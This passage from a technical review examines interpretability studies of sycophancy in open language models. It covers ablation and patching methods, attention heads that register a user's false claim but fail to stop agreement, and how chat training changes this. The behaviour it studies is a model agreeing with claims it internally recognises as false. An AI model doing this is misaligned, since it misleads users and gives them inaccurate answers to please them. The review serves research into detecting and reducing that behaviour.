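Raw logits also pose a problem, because an answer's logit can fall even when no component has acted against it. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of the vector's size. A strong push towards Sydney can make the vector longer, and the division then shrinks every other contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that this step alone can change logits substantially. In an invented example, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth score 14, 9 and 8, measured from the average over the vocabulary. If the vector's size grows by 10%, they score about 12.7, 8.2 and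 7.3, and Canberra's lead over Melbourne falls from 5 to about 4.5.

Rescaling also shrinks the gaps between options, so subtracting the unmentioned options doesn't correct for it. But it shrinks every gap by the same proportion, so Melbourne's lead over Perth also falls by about 9%. If Canberra's lead shrinks much more than that, rescaling isn't the explanation. Researchers can also remove the problem by recomputing the pressured logits with the plain run's scaling factor.

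### The sign of an ablation

Removing a brake on agreement should make the model agree more, and removing a suppressor of its knowledge should make it agree less. A drop in agreement isn't enough to identify a suppressor, because removing a component that promotes agreement also causes one. Removing the suppressor raises the logit for the correct answer, Canberra, while removing the agreement component lowers the logit for the user's answer, Sydney.

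Researchers should look for a brake on agreement in questions where the model resists the user, because removing a brake that has already failed changes little. They should look for a suppressor of the model's knowledge in questions where the model gives in, then repeat the ablation in the plain run, without user pressure, to check that pressure caused the effect. Testing for absent knowledge requires both true and false claims. If removing a component increases agreement with both equally, the component holds back agreement in general, and its effect is not evidence that the model recognised an error.

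All of this assumes that removing a component leaves the rest of the network unchanged, which is often untrue. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda measure this compensation, called *self-repair*, by comparing the removed head's direct contribution to the answer's logit with the actual change in that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

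Partial repair makes a component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this tolerable because compensation of about 70% still leaves a visible effect. Overcorrection is worse for a test that depends on the sign of the effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, and that later components sometimes restored more than the head had contributed. The right answer's logit then rises after the ablation, and a researcher would class the head as a suppressor when it had been supporting the right answer.

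The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation can also reverse the sign of a measured effect. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and the right answer's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been contributing to it. No other component came after that head, so only the rescaling of the final vector could have caused the rise.

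Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a more general account of why these choices matter. They asked four open chat models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a twin that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the margin between "true" and "false". The researchers then expressed any value *v* that an experimenter might impose on such a neuron as a dose:

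λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the twin minus its value on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the twin.

Suppose that a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin. The midpoint is 4 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4. This pushes the neuron four times as far from the midpoint toward "false" as the false statement does, rather than just removing the signal for "true". If the average over the whole dataset is 4, mean ablation gives this pair a dose of 0, as intended. But on a pair with values of 4.3 and 4.1, the same average gives a dose of −2. The doses therefore differ widely between questions, although the experimenter believes that every question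 received the same treatment.

Ahmad and colleagues also offer an explanation of self-repair. They tested 81 downstream directions, mostly single neurons, that write words related to truth or falsity. Within the range of doses that occur naturally, the contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 16 moved in the same direction as the main neurons, and the other 52, called *counterweights*, moved in the opposite direction. Many counterweights worked against the correct verdict even in the unaltered model, and their opposition shrank when the researchers weakened the main neurons. In an ablation study, this would look like the network repairing itself, but the counterweights are responding in the same way as before to a weaker signal.

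Rushing and Nanda judged self-repair too noisy to have a single explanation. The two studies also disagree about the rescaling step. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to it, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the changes they examined. The newer explanation may not generalise, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one true/false task at a single token, whereas Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65–91% of the variation at doses in between, depending on the model, but the relation did not hold at extreme doses. The proportion of counterweights also depends on how the researchers selected the directions.

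If counterweights are common, they make active suppression harder to identify. A component that lowers Canberra's logit under pressure could be a counterweight that lowers it just as much in the plain run. Pressure that weakens the accuracy pathway would also weaken its counterweights, so Canberra's logit would fall by less than the drop in the pathway's contribution to it.

Replacing a component's output with its output from the plain run avoids much of the uncertainty about doses, because the model produced the replacement for the same question. Chen and colleagues note that such a patch changes only the part of a head's output that depends on the opinion, while zeroing the head removes its entire output. They used patching to find the heads that carry the opinion, and zero ablation to test whether disabling those heads would reduce sycophancy without lowering accuracy too much.

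### Patching separately and together

Patching groups of components can show how the model loses the correct answer. The toy model from the previous section gives the expected patterns. In it, *D* is Canberra's logit minus Sydney's, which is 4 in the plain run. The table shows *D* in the pressured run after replacing the outputs of the accuracy components, the agreement components, or both with those from the plain run.

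| Cause of the wrong answer | No patch | Accuracy patch | Agreement patch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fails | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Pressure damps the accuracy pathway | −0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Another component writes against Canberra | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Opinion redirects retrieval | −0.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If inhibition fails, the accuracy components already behave as they do in the plain run, so patching them changes nothing. If pressure weakens those components, each patch recovers a different part of the drop in *D*, and full recovery takes both. If a separate component writes against Canberra, *D* stays at 1.6 even after both patches, and the missing 2.4 points indicate a component outside both groups. If retrieval is redirected, the opinion acts only through the retrieval components, so restoring either the heads that carry the opinion or the components that act on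 it is enough, and restoring both adds nothing.

These patterns would be less tidy in a real model. For instance, if the agreement components also caused the damping, patching them alone would restore the full margin, as in redirected retrieval. The accuracy patch would still distinguish the two accounts, because it would leave the separate pull towards Sydney in place, so *D* would reach only 2.

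Heimersheim and Nanda explain why patching one component at a time can miss the mechanism entirely. Suppose two heads each carry the user's opinion to the final position, and either is enough to produce "Sydney". If researchers replace one head's output in the pressured run with its output from the plain run, the other head still produces "Sydney", so neither head seems to matter. Putting either head's pressured output into the plain run changes the answer to "Sydney", which shows that both matter. Redundancy in the accuracy pathway has the reverse effect. If either of two heads can produce "Canberra", disrupting one in the plain run doesn't change the answer, but restoring one in the pressured run is enough to bring "Canberra" back. Researchers therefore need to patch in both directions, and to patch heads both separately and together.

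A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate ones does not prove that there are two mechanisms. When Ahmad and colleagues altered both of a model's main neurons, the downstream response at low doses exceeded the sum of the responses to altering each alone. They attribute this to the fact that when they altered only one neuron, the other still carried the same signal.

A successful patch also doesn't show where the failure began. A component's output in the plain run reflects the earlier layers of that run, so restoring a late retrieval head can bring back "Canberra" even if the head was working normally under pressure and had only received a distorted input. *Path patching* addresses this by changing only what one chosen component receives from another. If a suspected suppressor damps the accuracy pathway, patching the connection between them should restore "Canberra". If the suppressor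 writes against "Canberra" directly, patching its connection to the output should restore the answer.

Some studies replace single sparse-autoencoder features rather than whole outputs. The dictionary only approximates the original state, so converting a state into features and back changes it even without an edit. Kumarappan and Mujoo measured this on 50 questions. The conversion alone lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 9.4 percentage points, so they measured every edit against the converted state. One edit lowered the probability by a further 2.3 points. Measured against the original model, the drop would have appeared to be 11.7 points. This baseline removes the average effect of the conversion, but it cannot recover what the dictionary left out, so editing features cannot reveal any inhibitory mechanism that lies in that missing part.

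### Pushback that names no rival

When the user asks "Are you sure?", the only answer in the conversation is the model's own, "Canberra", and copying it would make the model more likely to keep that answer. If the model changes its answer anyway, the simple form of redirected retrieval cannot explain the change.

If active suppression only lowers the score of the model's original answer, the model should switch to its second choice. Suppose the plain run gives scores of 14 for Canberra, 11 for Sydney, 9 for Melbourne and 8 for Perth. If doubt lowers Canberra to 10 and changes nothing else, the model should answer Sydney. If the model frequently skips its second choice, something must also be promoting a particular alternative.

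Failed inhibition is harder to test this way, because the claim that the model might wrongly accept is "your answer is wrong", and accepting it means moving away from Canberra. If a component lowers Canberra's logit in response to doubt, and a brake should have stopped that component, then failed inhibition and active suppression are both true. Absent knowledge predicts that the model will abandon correct and incorrect first answers equally often when doubted, if it was equally confident in them. Without matched confidence, the comparison would mostly measure how much more confident the model is when it is right.

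Doubt might also flatten the model's preferences generally, which fits Tran's interpretation of a bare challenge as something like added randomness. If every logit shrank towards the average by the same proportion, sampled answers would change more often, even though nothing had acted on Canberra in particular. But the options would keep the same ranking, so taking the highest-scoring answer each time, instead of sampling, excludes this explanation.

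Probes can detect information in a component's output, but they don't show what the component does with it. Chen and colleagues inferred that certain heads suppress the original answer after pushback, partly because probes could read the correct answer from those heads' outputs. But a probe can read the answer equally well from a head that adds two units along Canberra's direction and from one that subtracts two units, since both outputs depend on which answer is correct. The model also might not use the information the probe reads. The researchers compared their probes with others trained on shuffled labels, which guards against high accuracy that comes only from some answer letters being more common, but this comparison can't show whether a head raises or lowers the answer. Researchers can test that by measuring the head's output along Canberra's stored direction, or by ablating the head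 and checking which way Canberra's logit moves.

### Yielding and resisting under the same pressure

With the same prompt wording, a model gives in to the user on some questions and not on others. Comparing the two groups can show why, including whether the detector was inactive or was active but outweighed when the model gave in. Active suppression predicts that a suppressor is more active on the questions where the model gives in, while redirected retrieval predicts that the retrieval heads carry the user's answer on those questions.

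The pressure has to be identical across the cases compared, or the comparison may detect the form of the pressure instead of the model's response to it. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained detectors on internal states to predict whether a model would give in. At layer 13, a detector trained on one form of pressure reached an AUROC of 0.821, and one trained on four forms together reached 0.925. They credit the more varied training data. But the rate of giving in ranged from about 76% to 98% across the four forms, so a detector could have improved its predictions just by identifying the form of pressure.

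The questions also differ between the groups. A model is more likely to keep the right answer when its support for that answer was strong to begin with, and this could explain the whole difference between the groups. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching questions on the margin between the top two answers in the plain run. They should also concentrate on layers before the answer appears, because late components write whatever answer the model is about to give and so will differ between "Canberra" and "Sydney" whichever account is right.

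A stronger design would compare different suggestions on the same question. A model might agree with "I think it's Sydney" but not with "I think it's Perth", even though its initial support for Canberra is the same in both cases. The wrong answers still differ in plausibility, but researchers could adjust for this using their logits in the run without a suggestion. Chen and colleagues already tried all three wrong options on each question when selecting which questions to use. They kept only questions where at least one option changed the model's answer, and analysed the option with the strongest effect. The options that did not change the same model's answer on those questions would provide the missing comparison.

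## Evidence that an error signal holds agreement back

If something in a model holds agreement back, removing it should make the model accept more false claims without making it less knowledgeable. Pandey reports this result in Gemma-2-2B, a small open chat model from Google. Silencing 13 of its 208 attention heads raised its agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements true or false went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to hold agreement back, at least in that model. But silencing the corresponding heads in Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, made it agree less, and the experiments provide little evidence about why such a restraint fails when a model gives in.

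### How Pandey found the heads

Pandey gave each model two tasks. In one, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks if it is correct, as in "I believe the answer to 'What is the capital of Australia?' is Sydney. Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a bare statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", is true. Each task paired right answers with wrong ones. The two tasks used different questions, so a head couldn't rank highly in both just by responding to particular names.

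For each head, Pandey measured how much its output at the last token of the prompt depended on whether the claim was true:

importance = ‖*W*ₒ(*v*wrong − *v*right)‖

Here *v*wrong and *v*right are the head's average outputs on wrong and right claims, *W*ₒ is the matrix that maps those outputs into the residual stream, and the bars mean the length of the resulting vector. A high value means the head's contribution to the residual stream differs greatly between wrong and right claims. It doesn't show whether that difference pushes the model towards agreeing or disagreeing.

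Pandey then compared the top heads from the two tasks, setting the length of each list to the square root of the model's total number of heads. For Gemma-2-2B, this gives 15 heads per list. The two lists shared 13 heads, while two random lists of that length would share about one. Pandey repeated the comparison in twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The shared fraction ranged from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

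Some heads might rank highly in any task, so Pandey tried other comparisons. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads still matched when the second task was a different kind of factual question that required judging correctness, but only 5 matched when the second task required no such judgement. The signal may still be broader than factual error. Among the 100 sparse-autoencoder features that responded most strongly in each task in Llama-3.1-8B, the task with users' false claims shared 41 with the false-statement task, but also 24 with a task about whether film reviews were positive or negative.

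Path patching showed that the connections between heads matched too. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effect of each connection in the user task correlated at 0.993 with its effect in the true/false task. In Phi-4, where the comparison also covered a third task in which the prompt told the model to lie, the correlations were 0.988 to 0.995. The results of patching single heads were less uniform. When Pandey ranked heads by the effect of patching them, the top 15 for the user and true/false tasks had 10 heads in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

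These results are evidence against the explanation that the models lack the relevant knowledge, because their internal states distinguish a user's false claim from a true one. They are also evidence against a silent detector, which would respond to the bare statement about Sydney but not to the same claim made by a user. They don't yet show that the detector responds but is outweighed when the model agrees, because the averages mix claims that the model rejected with claims that it accepted. A signal present only when the model rejected the claim could produce the same averages.

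Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim in one of Pandey's test sets. A probe trained to separate wrong from right user claims in that model could also separate false from true bare statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. The training claims came from other questions in the same format, so the model probably agreed with nearly all of the false ones too. If so, the signal was present even when the model agreed with false claims. Qwen3-8B's own true/false judgements were only 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing if half the statements were true. Its internal states contained the information, but its answers hardly reflected it in either task.

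A probe can't establish that this information means the model has detected an error. A model that knows Australia's capital also assigns "Sydney" a lower probability than "Canberra" in a sentence about it, and a head could be responding to that difference. Testing whether the signal affects agreement requires removing it and measuring how agreement changes.

### Why the Gemma result looks like a brake

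Silencing the heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims by 53 percentage points. This would be expected if the heads hold agreement back. If they promoted agreement or suppressed the correct answer, silencing them would lower agreement. The model had previously resisted 72% of the false claims, so silencing the heads reversed at least 53 of those 72 points, or about three quarters of the cases in which it had resisted.

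The content of the error signal is also consistent with it holding agreement back. Pandey compared the direction that marks a claim as wrong with the stored directions for words in Gemma's vocabulary. The "wrong" end pointed towards words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other end towards "yup", "agreed" and "yes". A head that writes the "wrong" end therefore inhibits agreement directly, by making a refusal to agree more likely and a "yes" less likely.

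Pandey also silenced random heads with outputs of matching size, to check that the effect was specific to the shared heads. The table shows how far silencing each group moved the margin between agreeing and disagreeing, in logits. Positive numbers are shifts towards agreement.

| Model | Heads silenced | Shared heads | Matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
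| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

Silencing the shared heads shifted five of the six models towards agreement, although in Mistral-7B silencing the matched heads had nearly as large an effect. In Qwen3-8B, agreement fell by 61 points from its starting level of 100%, so the shared heads in this model seem, on balance, to support agreement. Agreement couldn't have risen above 100%, but that ceiling doesn't explain such a large fall. General damage doesn't explain it well either, since silencing the matched heads in this model had almost no effect.

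The signs may be opposite because silencing a head removes more than the signal used to find it. Pandey selected heads by the *difference* between their outputs on wrong and right claims. Setting a head's output to zero removes that difference, but also the part of the output that is the same in both cases. That shared part might favour "no" in Gemma and "yes" in Qwen. If so, silencing the heads would change how likely each model is to answer "yes", whether or not the user was right.

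Agreement with *true* claims would show whether this happened in Gemma, but Pandey doesn't report that figure for the silenced model.

Activation patching avoids part of the problem, because it replaces the heads' outputs on a false claim with their outputs on a true one and leaves in place whatever the two outputs share. In Mistral-7B, patching the shared heads recovered 19.4% of the difference in margin between the two kinds of claim, compared with 1.0% for random heads. So the signal influences whether the model accepts what the user says, but in Mistral-7B it accounts for only a modest part of that decision.

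### Do the heads "drive agreement"?

Pandey concludes that the heads that detect a false statement also "drive agreement" with it. That description fits Qwen3-8B but contradicts the main result for Gemma-2-2B, where silencing the heads should have reduced agreement if they drove it. Pandey elsewhere describes the same circuit as "required for resisting user pressure", which fits the Gemma result much better.

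A second experiment gives the "drive agreement" wording some support, because heads that only hold agreement back shouldn't produce it on their own. Pandey ablated every attention head and then restored the shared heads a few at a time. With two heads restored, Gemma-2-2B agreed with false claims at least as often as the intact model, which agreed 32% of the time in that test. Its highest rate with some of the shared heads restored was 58%. Phi-4 agreed 41% of the time with a single head restored, compared with 1% when intact.

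However, a model without its attention heads has almost no information about the prompt at the final position, so the first restored head supplies most of what is available there. If that head brings over the words "Am I correct?", this alone might make "yes" a likely reply. Phi-4's agreement rate also ended up 41 times as high as normal, so the restored head was hardly reproducing the model's usual behaviour. The experiment shows that these heads can lead to agreement when nearly everything else is missing, but it is weak evidence about their role in the intact model.

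The paper's title, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, also makes a claim about the cases in which the model gives in. But silencing the heads is informative mainly about cases in which Gemma resisted the user with the heads intact and gave in without them. To explain why the intact model accepted 28% of false claims, Pandey would need to show that the heads produced their signal on those claims and that something outweighed it.

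Pandey comes closest to this by applying the logit lens separately to prompts where the model gave in and prompts where it resisted, then measuring the difference between the two groups' average margins at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, this difference reached 20.1 at layer 19 and shrank to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 6.6 to 3.5. Pandey interprets the pattern as detection followed by an override.

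But a difference between groups can't show what happened within either one. Suppose the margin in favour of rejecting the user's claim fell from 20 at layer 19 to a final value of 7 when the model resisted, and from 0 to −2 when it gave in. The difference between the groups would fall from 20 to 9, much as in Gemma, although the model never favoured rejecting the claims it went on to accept. In an override, the margin would favour the truth in the middle layers and then reverse on the same prompts. Pandey would have to plot the two groups separately to show this.

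### Why accuracy survived

Gemma's accuracy at judging statements stays stable without these heads, although one would expect it to fall if they carry the signal that a claim is false. Pandey takes this as evidence that the circuit "controls deference, not knowledge", but that doesn't explain how the model still recognises false statements.

Part of the answer may be that the heads only pass on a judgement made earlier in the model. The most important shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend to the same places whether the claim is true or false, mainly punctuation and words such as "Am" and "correct" near the end of the prompt. The information they copy from those places differs, so earlier components must already have compared the claim with the model's stored knowledge. Other heads can presumably copy the result too.

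Path patching supports this view. In the true/false task, connections from the shared heads restored on average 355 times as much of the margin as connections from other heads. The shared heads can therefore change the model's verdict, although the model can reach a similar overall accuracy without them and so does not need them to judge most statements.

The remaining signal might be enough to reject a bare statement but too weak to outweigh a user's opinion. In an invented example, the evidence against Sydney adds 3 points to "no", of which the shared heads carry 2, and a user's opinion adds 2 points to "yes". With the heads in place, "no" wins by 3 points on the bare statement and by 1 against the user. Without them, "no" still wins by 1 on the bare statement but loses by 1 against the user. Removing the heads therefore leaves the model's knowledge intact but makes it agree with the user.

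A less interesting possible explanation is that the model became more likely to say "yes" in both tasks. Its accuracy could stay near 70% because it would recognise more true statements but fewer false ones. For example, with equal numbers of true and false statements, a model that recognises 69% of each has an accuracy of 69%. If it then recognised 98% of the true statements but only 42% of the false ones, its accuracy would be 70%. Separate figures for true and false statements would reveal this shift.

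The evidence from other models adds little. Qwen2.5-32B kept its accuracy when Pandey silenced its shared heads (68.5% before and 67.5% after), but Qwen3-8B's accuracy started at 50%, so it had little room to fall. These figures also measure how accurately the models judge statements, so they don't show whether a model with silenced heads would still recall "Canberra" when simply asked for the capital of Australia.

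### What training changed

If training makes a model agree less, it may have strengthened the signal that holds agreement back or weakened the tendency to agree. Pandey compared Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but newer chat training. The older model agreed with 39% of false claims, and the newer one agreed with 3.5%. The number of top attention heads shared between tasks changed much less, from 57 of 72 in the older model to 51 in the newer one.

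Pandey then removed from each model's residual stream the direction that separates wrong user claims from right ones. This method, *projection ablation*, deletes only the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. The middle column of the table shows the original rate plus the increase Pandey reported.

| Model | Agreement with false claims | With the direction removed | Increase, in points |
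|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39% | 49.5% | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5% | 30.5% | 27 |

In Pandey's interpretation, the new training weakened the pathway to agreement and left the error signal in place. But removing the brake had a larger effect after the new training, which suggests that the brake also became stronger. In the toy model introduced earlier, the brake reduces the pull of agreement, *g*, by *gk*, where *k* is the fraction held back. If training had only reduced *g*, then *gk* would also have shrunk, and removing the brake should have had a smaller effect.

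Changes in percentages near zero are hard to compare with changes near 40%, so this comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of agreements to disagreements. On that scale, removing the direction raised agreement by about 0.4 in the older model and 2.5 in the newer one, Llama-3.3-70B. Agreement in Llama-3.3-70B rose from 3.5% to 30.5%, whereas an increase of 0.4 would have raised it to only about 5%. The newer model therefore seems to depend much more on the error signal when it disagrees.

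Stronger inhibition through this direction doesn't explain the whole improvement. Even with the direction removed, the newer model agreed with 30.5% of false claims, compared with 49.5% for the older one. Something else had changed, perhaps a weaker tendency to agree, stronger support for the right answer, or inhibition that doesn't use this direction. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and new chat training changes many things at once.

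The second pair of models is Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral with added preference training. The correlation between the two tasks' head rankings was almost the same before and after that training (0.846 and 0.848), yet Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral. The shared heads survived both this increase and a tenfold fall in sycophancy, so their survival is poor evidence of how well the error signal holds agreement back.

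Pandey also trained two models to resist false claims, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The 1,000 training pairs were balanced, with the preferred response correcting the user when they were wrong and agreeing when they were right, so a model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. A control, which Pandey calls sham training, used the same prompts but shuffled which response counted as preferred.

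Agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. (Gemma's untreated rate was 28% in the silencing experiment, so figures are comparable only within an experiment.) A probe trained on users' claims still detected false statements about as well as before. In Mistral-7B its AUROC was 0.844 before training, 0.836 after it and 0.843 after the sham. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 0.674, 0.648 and 0.676. Pandey had decided in advance to treat scores that differed by less than 0.05 as equivalent.

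So the training didn't need to create an error signal, and the existing one was still readable afterwards. The training could have given that signal more influence or weakened the model's tendency to agree, since a probe would read the signal equally well in both cases. The sham control rules out the possibility that any training on these prompts would have had the same effect on the probe, but it doesn't show which of these two changes occurred.

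One further measurement suggests that training made the error signal hold agreement back more strongly. Removing the false-statement direction from Mistral-7B reduced what Pandey calls sycophancy by 14% before training and by 22% after it. These figures more plausibly describe the margin by which the model distinguishes users' wrong claims from right ones than the rate at which it agrees. Removing an error signal should have raised the rate of agreement, and that rate was only 2% after training, so a 22% reduction would have been less than half a percentage point. If the figures do describe the margin, the trained model relied more on the false-statement direction when responding to users.

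A cleaner test would disable the shared heads in the model before and after the training. If the training only strengthened those heads' ability to reduce agreement, both versions should agree with users about equally often once the heads are disabled. If it weakened the model's underlying tendency to agree, the trained version should still agree less often.

### Larger models, conversations and opinions

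The silencing result doesn't clearly carry over to large models. When Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, agreement rose by 3.5 points (95% confidence interval −10 to +17). The effect in Llama-3.3-70B was 3 points. In Mistral-7B, the same kind of ablation had a clear effect on Pandey's measure (12.9%, compared with 0.5% for random heads). The heads therefore pass this test of necessity in the 7-billion-parameter model but not in the 70-billion-parameter models.

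Pandey attributes the lack of a clear effect from ablation to redundancy, since the 57 heads are only 1.1% of the model's total and others may have the same function. Patching gives this explanation some support, because the shared heads recovered about 13% of the margin in both 70-billion-parameter models and random heads recovered almost none. But it also implies that most of the difference between the model's responses to right and wrong claims depends on other components. Ablation might therefore have had no clear effect because the signal that holds agreement back is mainly outside the 57 heads.

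In Qwen2.5-72B, some of what holds agreement back may be in the MLP layers. Pandey ablated 16 of them one at a time. Removing the MLP in layer 62 shifted the margin towards agreement by 4.0 logits, and removing the one in layer 78 shifted it by 4.7. Neither removal had much effect on the shared heads' signal, so these MLPs must influence the answer by another route. Removing the MLP in layer 70 had the opposite effect, −1.7. These results are consistent with some layers holding agreement back and others promoting it, although ablating a whole MLP near the end of a network can distort its answers for many reasons.

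The prompts also limit the conclusions. Every conversation had a single turn, so the experiments don't show whether the same heads help a model keep its answer when a user objects to it or asks "Are you sure?" The user also asked directly for a verdict, which may engage the error signal more than an opinion mentioned in passing would. Pandey doesn't report first asking the questions without the user's claim to check that the model knew the answers. Some of the false claims that a model accepted may therefore have concerned facts it didn't know, so the 28% and 81% are rates of agreement with false claims in general, not just sycophantic agreement.

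Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, that the heads probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by contrasting wrong opinions with right ones. Their description of the method is fair. Both kinds of prompt contain an opinion in the same wording, so the comparison cancels out anything the model does merely because the user has an opinion.

The objection is serious if the heads are meant to explain why the model moves toward a user's opinion, but it does little to weaken the idea that they hold agreement back, because heads with that role should track whether the user is right. Chen and colleagues looked for the components that carry the user's opinion, and ablating those reduced sycophancy, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. The two results are compatible if one set of heads carries the user's answer and another responds when that answer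 is wrong.

Pandey's experiments with matters of taste also suggest that the error signal is specific to facts. When a user made a contested claim such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", many of the same heads ranked highly, but they wrote in a direction almost at right angles to the factual one (cosine similarity below 0.14). Silencing them changed agreement only slightly, and the direction of the change varied between models; in Llama-3.3-70B, agreement fell by 6.5 points. A mechanism that holds agreement back by recognising factual errors would have no error to detect in such claims.

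### Weakened independent judgement in NeuroCogMap

Sun and colleagues also describe sycophancy as a weakening of control, but they use a different kind of evidence. The main map in NeuroCogMap sorts features of Gemma-2-2B into 270 groups. It covers the base model, whereas Pandey tested the chat-trained version. A language model named each group from the texts that activated it most, and three people checked a sample of 60 descriptions.

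For their main sycophancy analysis, Sun and colleagues used the feedback part of a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user asks for comments on a piece of writing and hints at what they think of it. Sun and colleagues compared responses that kept an independent judgement with responses that followed the hint. In each, they measured the *coupling* between pairs of feature groups, meaning how closely the groups' activity rose and fell together over the answer.

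Several groups whose names suggest evaluation or control were more strongly coupled with each other in independent responses. The differences are between correlations after Fisher's *z* transformation. The largest reported difference was 0.28, for the coupling between "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Decision-Initiation Module". On this scale, 0.28 is the difference between a correlation of 0.30 and one of about 0.53. "Self-Refusal Detection" was also more strongly coupled with "Legal-Moral Evaluation" (by 0.17) and "Decision-Initiation Module" (by 0.13), as was "Causal Extraction" with "Contradiction Analysis" (by 0.15).

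The differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹⁴), but they are modest compared with others in the same study. When Sun and colleagues compared successful refusals of harmful requests with failed ones, the coupling between one pair of groups differed by 1.21. They therefore describe sycophancy as a distributed weakening of independent judgement, with no single circuit responsible.

They infer that circuits for detecting conflict and evaluating norms actively maintain independent responses. These circuits would then act as a brake on agreement, and their weakening would be a failure of inhibition. But the measurements are all correlational, and they come from answers the model had already written. A reply that criticises a user's argument contains objections, contradictions and judgements, so features that respond to such language will be active together whatever led the model to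 write it. The differences could result from the independent reply rather than cause it.

Some of the interpretation also rests on names. Sun and colleagues describe the links to "Self-Refusal Detection" as inhibitory control, but they measured whether these groups were active at the same time, not whether one group reduced the activity of another or lowered the score of an agreeable reply. They note that coupling alone doesn't establish the direction of influence. To narrow the possibilities, they compared the directions that features write with the directions that features in later layers read, but this shows only where a signal could travel, not that it does.

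Their finding that sycophancy involves control-related groups more than content-related ones is also not decisive. When the researchers combined the groups into broader capabilities, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. And because they compared absolute differences, which treat increases and decreases alike, the comparison alone can't show that control was weaker in sycophantic responses.

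To test causation, Sun and colleagues steered models by strengthening up to three feature groups that had been less active in the unwanted responses and weakening up to three that had been more active. They chose the steering strength on separate examples. In Gemma-2-2B, steering raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. They report that the method also supported interventions on the other failures they studied, including sycophancy.

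Because the method strengthens some groups and weakens others, a fall in sycophancy could come from stronger inhibition of agreement or a weaker tendency to agree. It could also come from a generally more critical tone, which would look like independence in a test where users hope for praise. A more specific experiment, suggested by Pandey's approach, would suppress only the groups that were more active in independent responses and then ask the model about true and false factual claims. If those groups inhibit agreement in response to error, agreement should rise mainly for the false claims.

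## Evidence that a stated opinion redirects the search for an answer

When a user states a wrong opinion, the attention heads that normally retrieve the right answer seem to retrieve the user's answer instead. Researchers have traced this in open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, mostly with multiple-choice questions. Their results fit redirected retrieval better than failed inhibition or active suppression, although some researchers describe what they found as suppression or even erasure.

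### A preference that never forms

Wang and colleagues put an opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B" in front of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. The opinion always named a randomly chosen wrong option. Seven models of similar size agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions a model would have got wrong anyway, so they aren't rates of sycophantic agreement in the strict sense.

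They then used the logit lens to track the scores of the answer options across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first ten layers, the right answer and the user's answer scored about the same, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Results for the two kinds of prompt diverged between layers 16 and 19. The right answer pulled ahead when the prompt contained no opinion, while the user's answer pulled ahead when it did, with a turning point near layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the turning point came at layer 22.

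In the pressured run, the model didn't form a strong preference for the right answer at any layer. This counts against a late override, in which Canberra would lead for a few layers and then fall behind. The Decision Score always gives the leading option a score of 1, so a regular early lead for the right answer would have been visible. However, the score can't show whether the right answer's own logit fell. The curves also average over many questions, so they could hide a minority in which the right answer led for a while. The model might also represent the right answer in a form that the logit lens can't decode.

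The paper describes this result in two inconsistent ways. In one place, it says opinions "prevent the emergence" of a preference for the fact, which fits redirected retrieval or a damped accuracy pathway. In the conclusion, it says they "actively suppress" what the model has learned. That would require a component that works against the right answer, which Wang and colleagues didn't look for.

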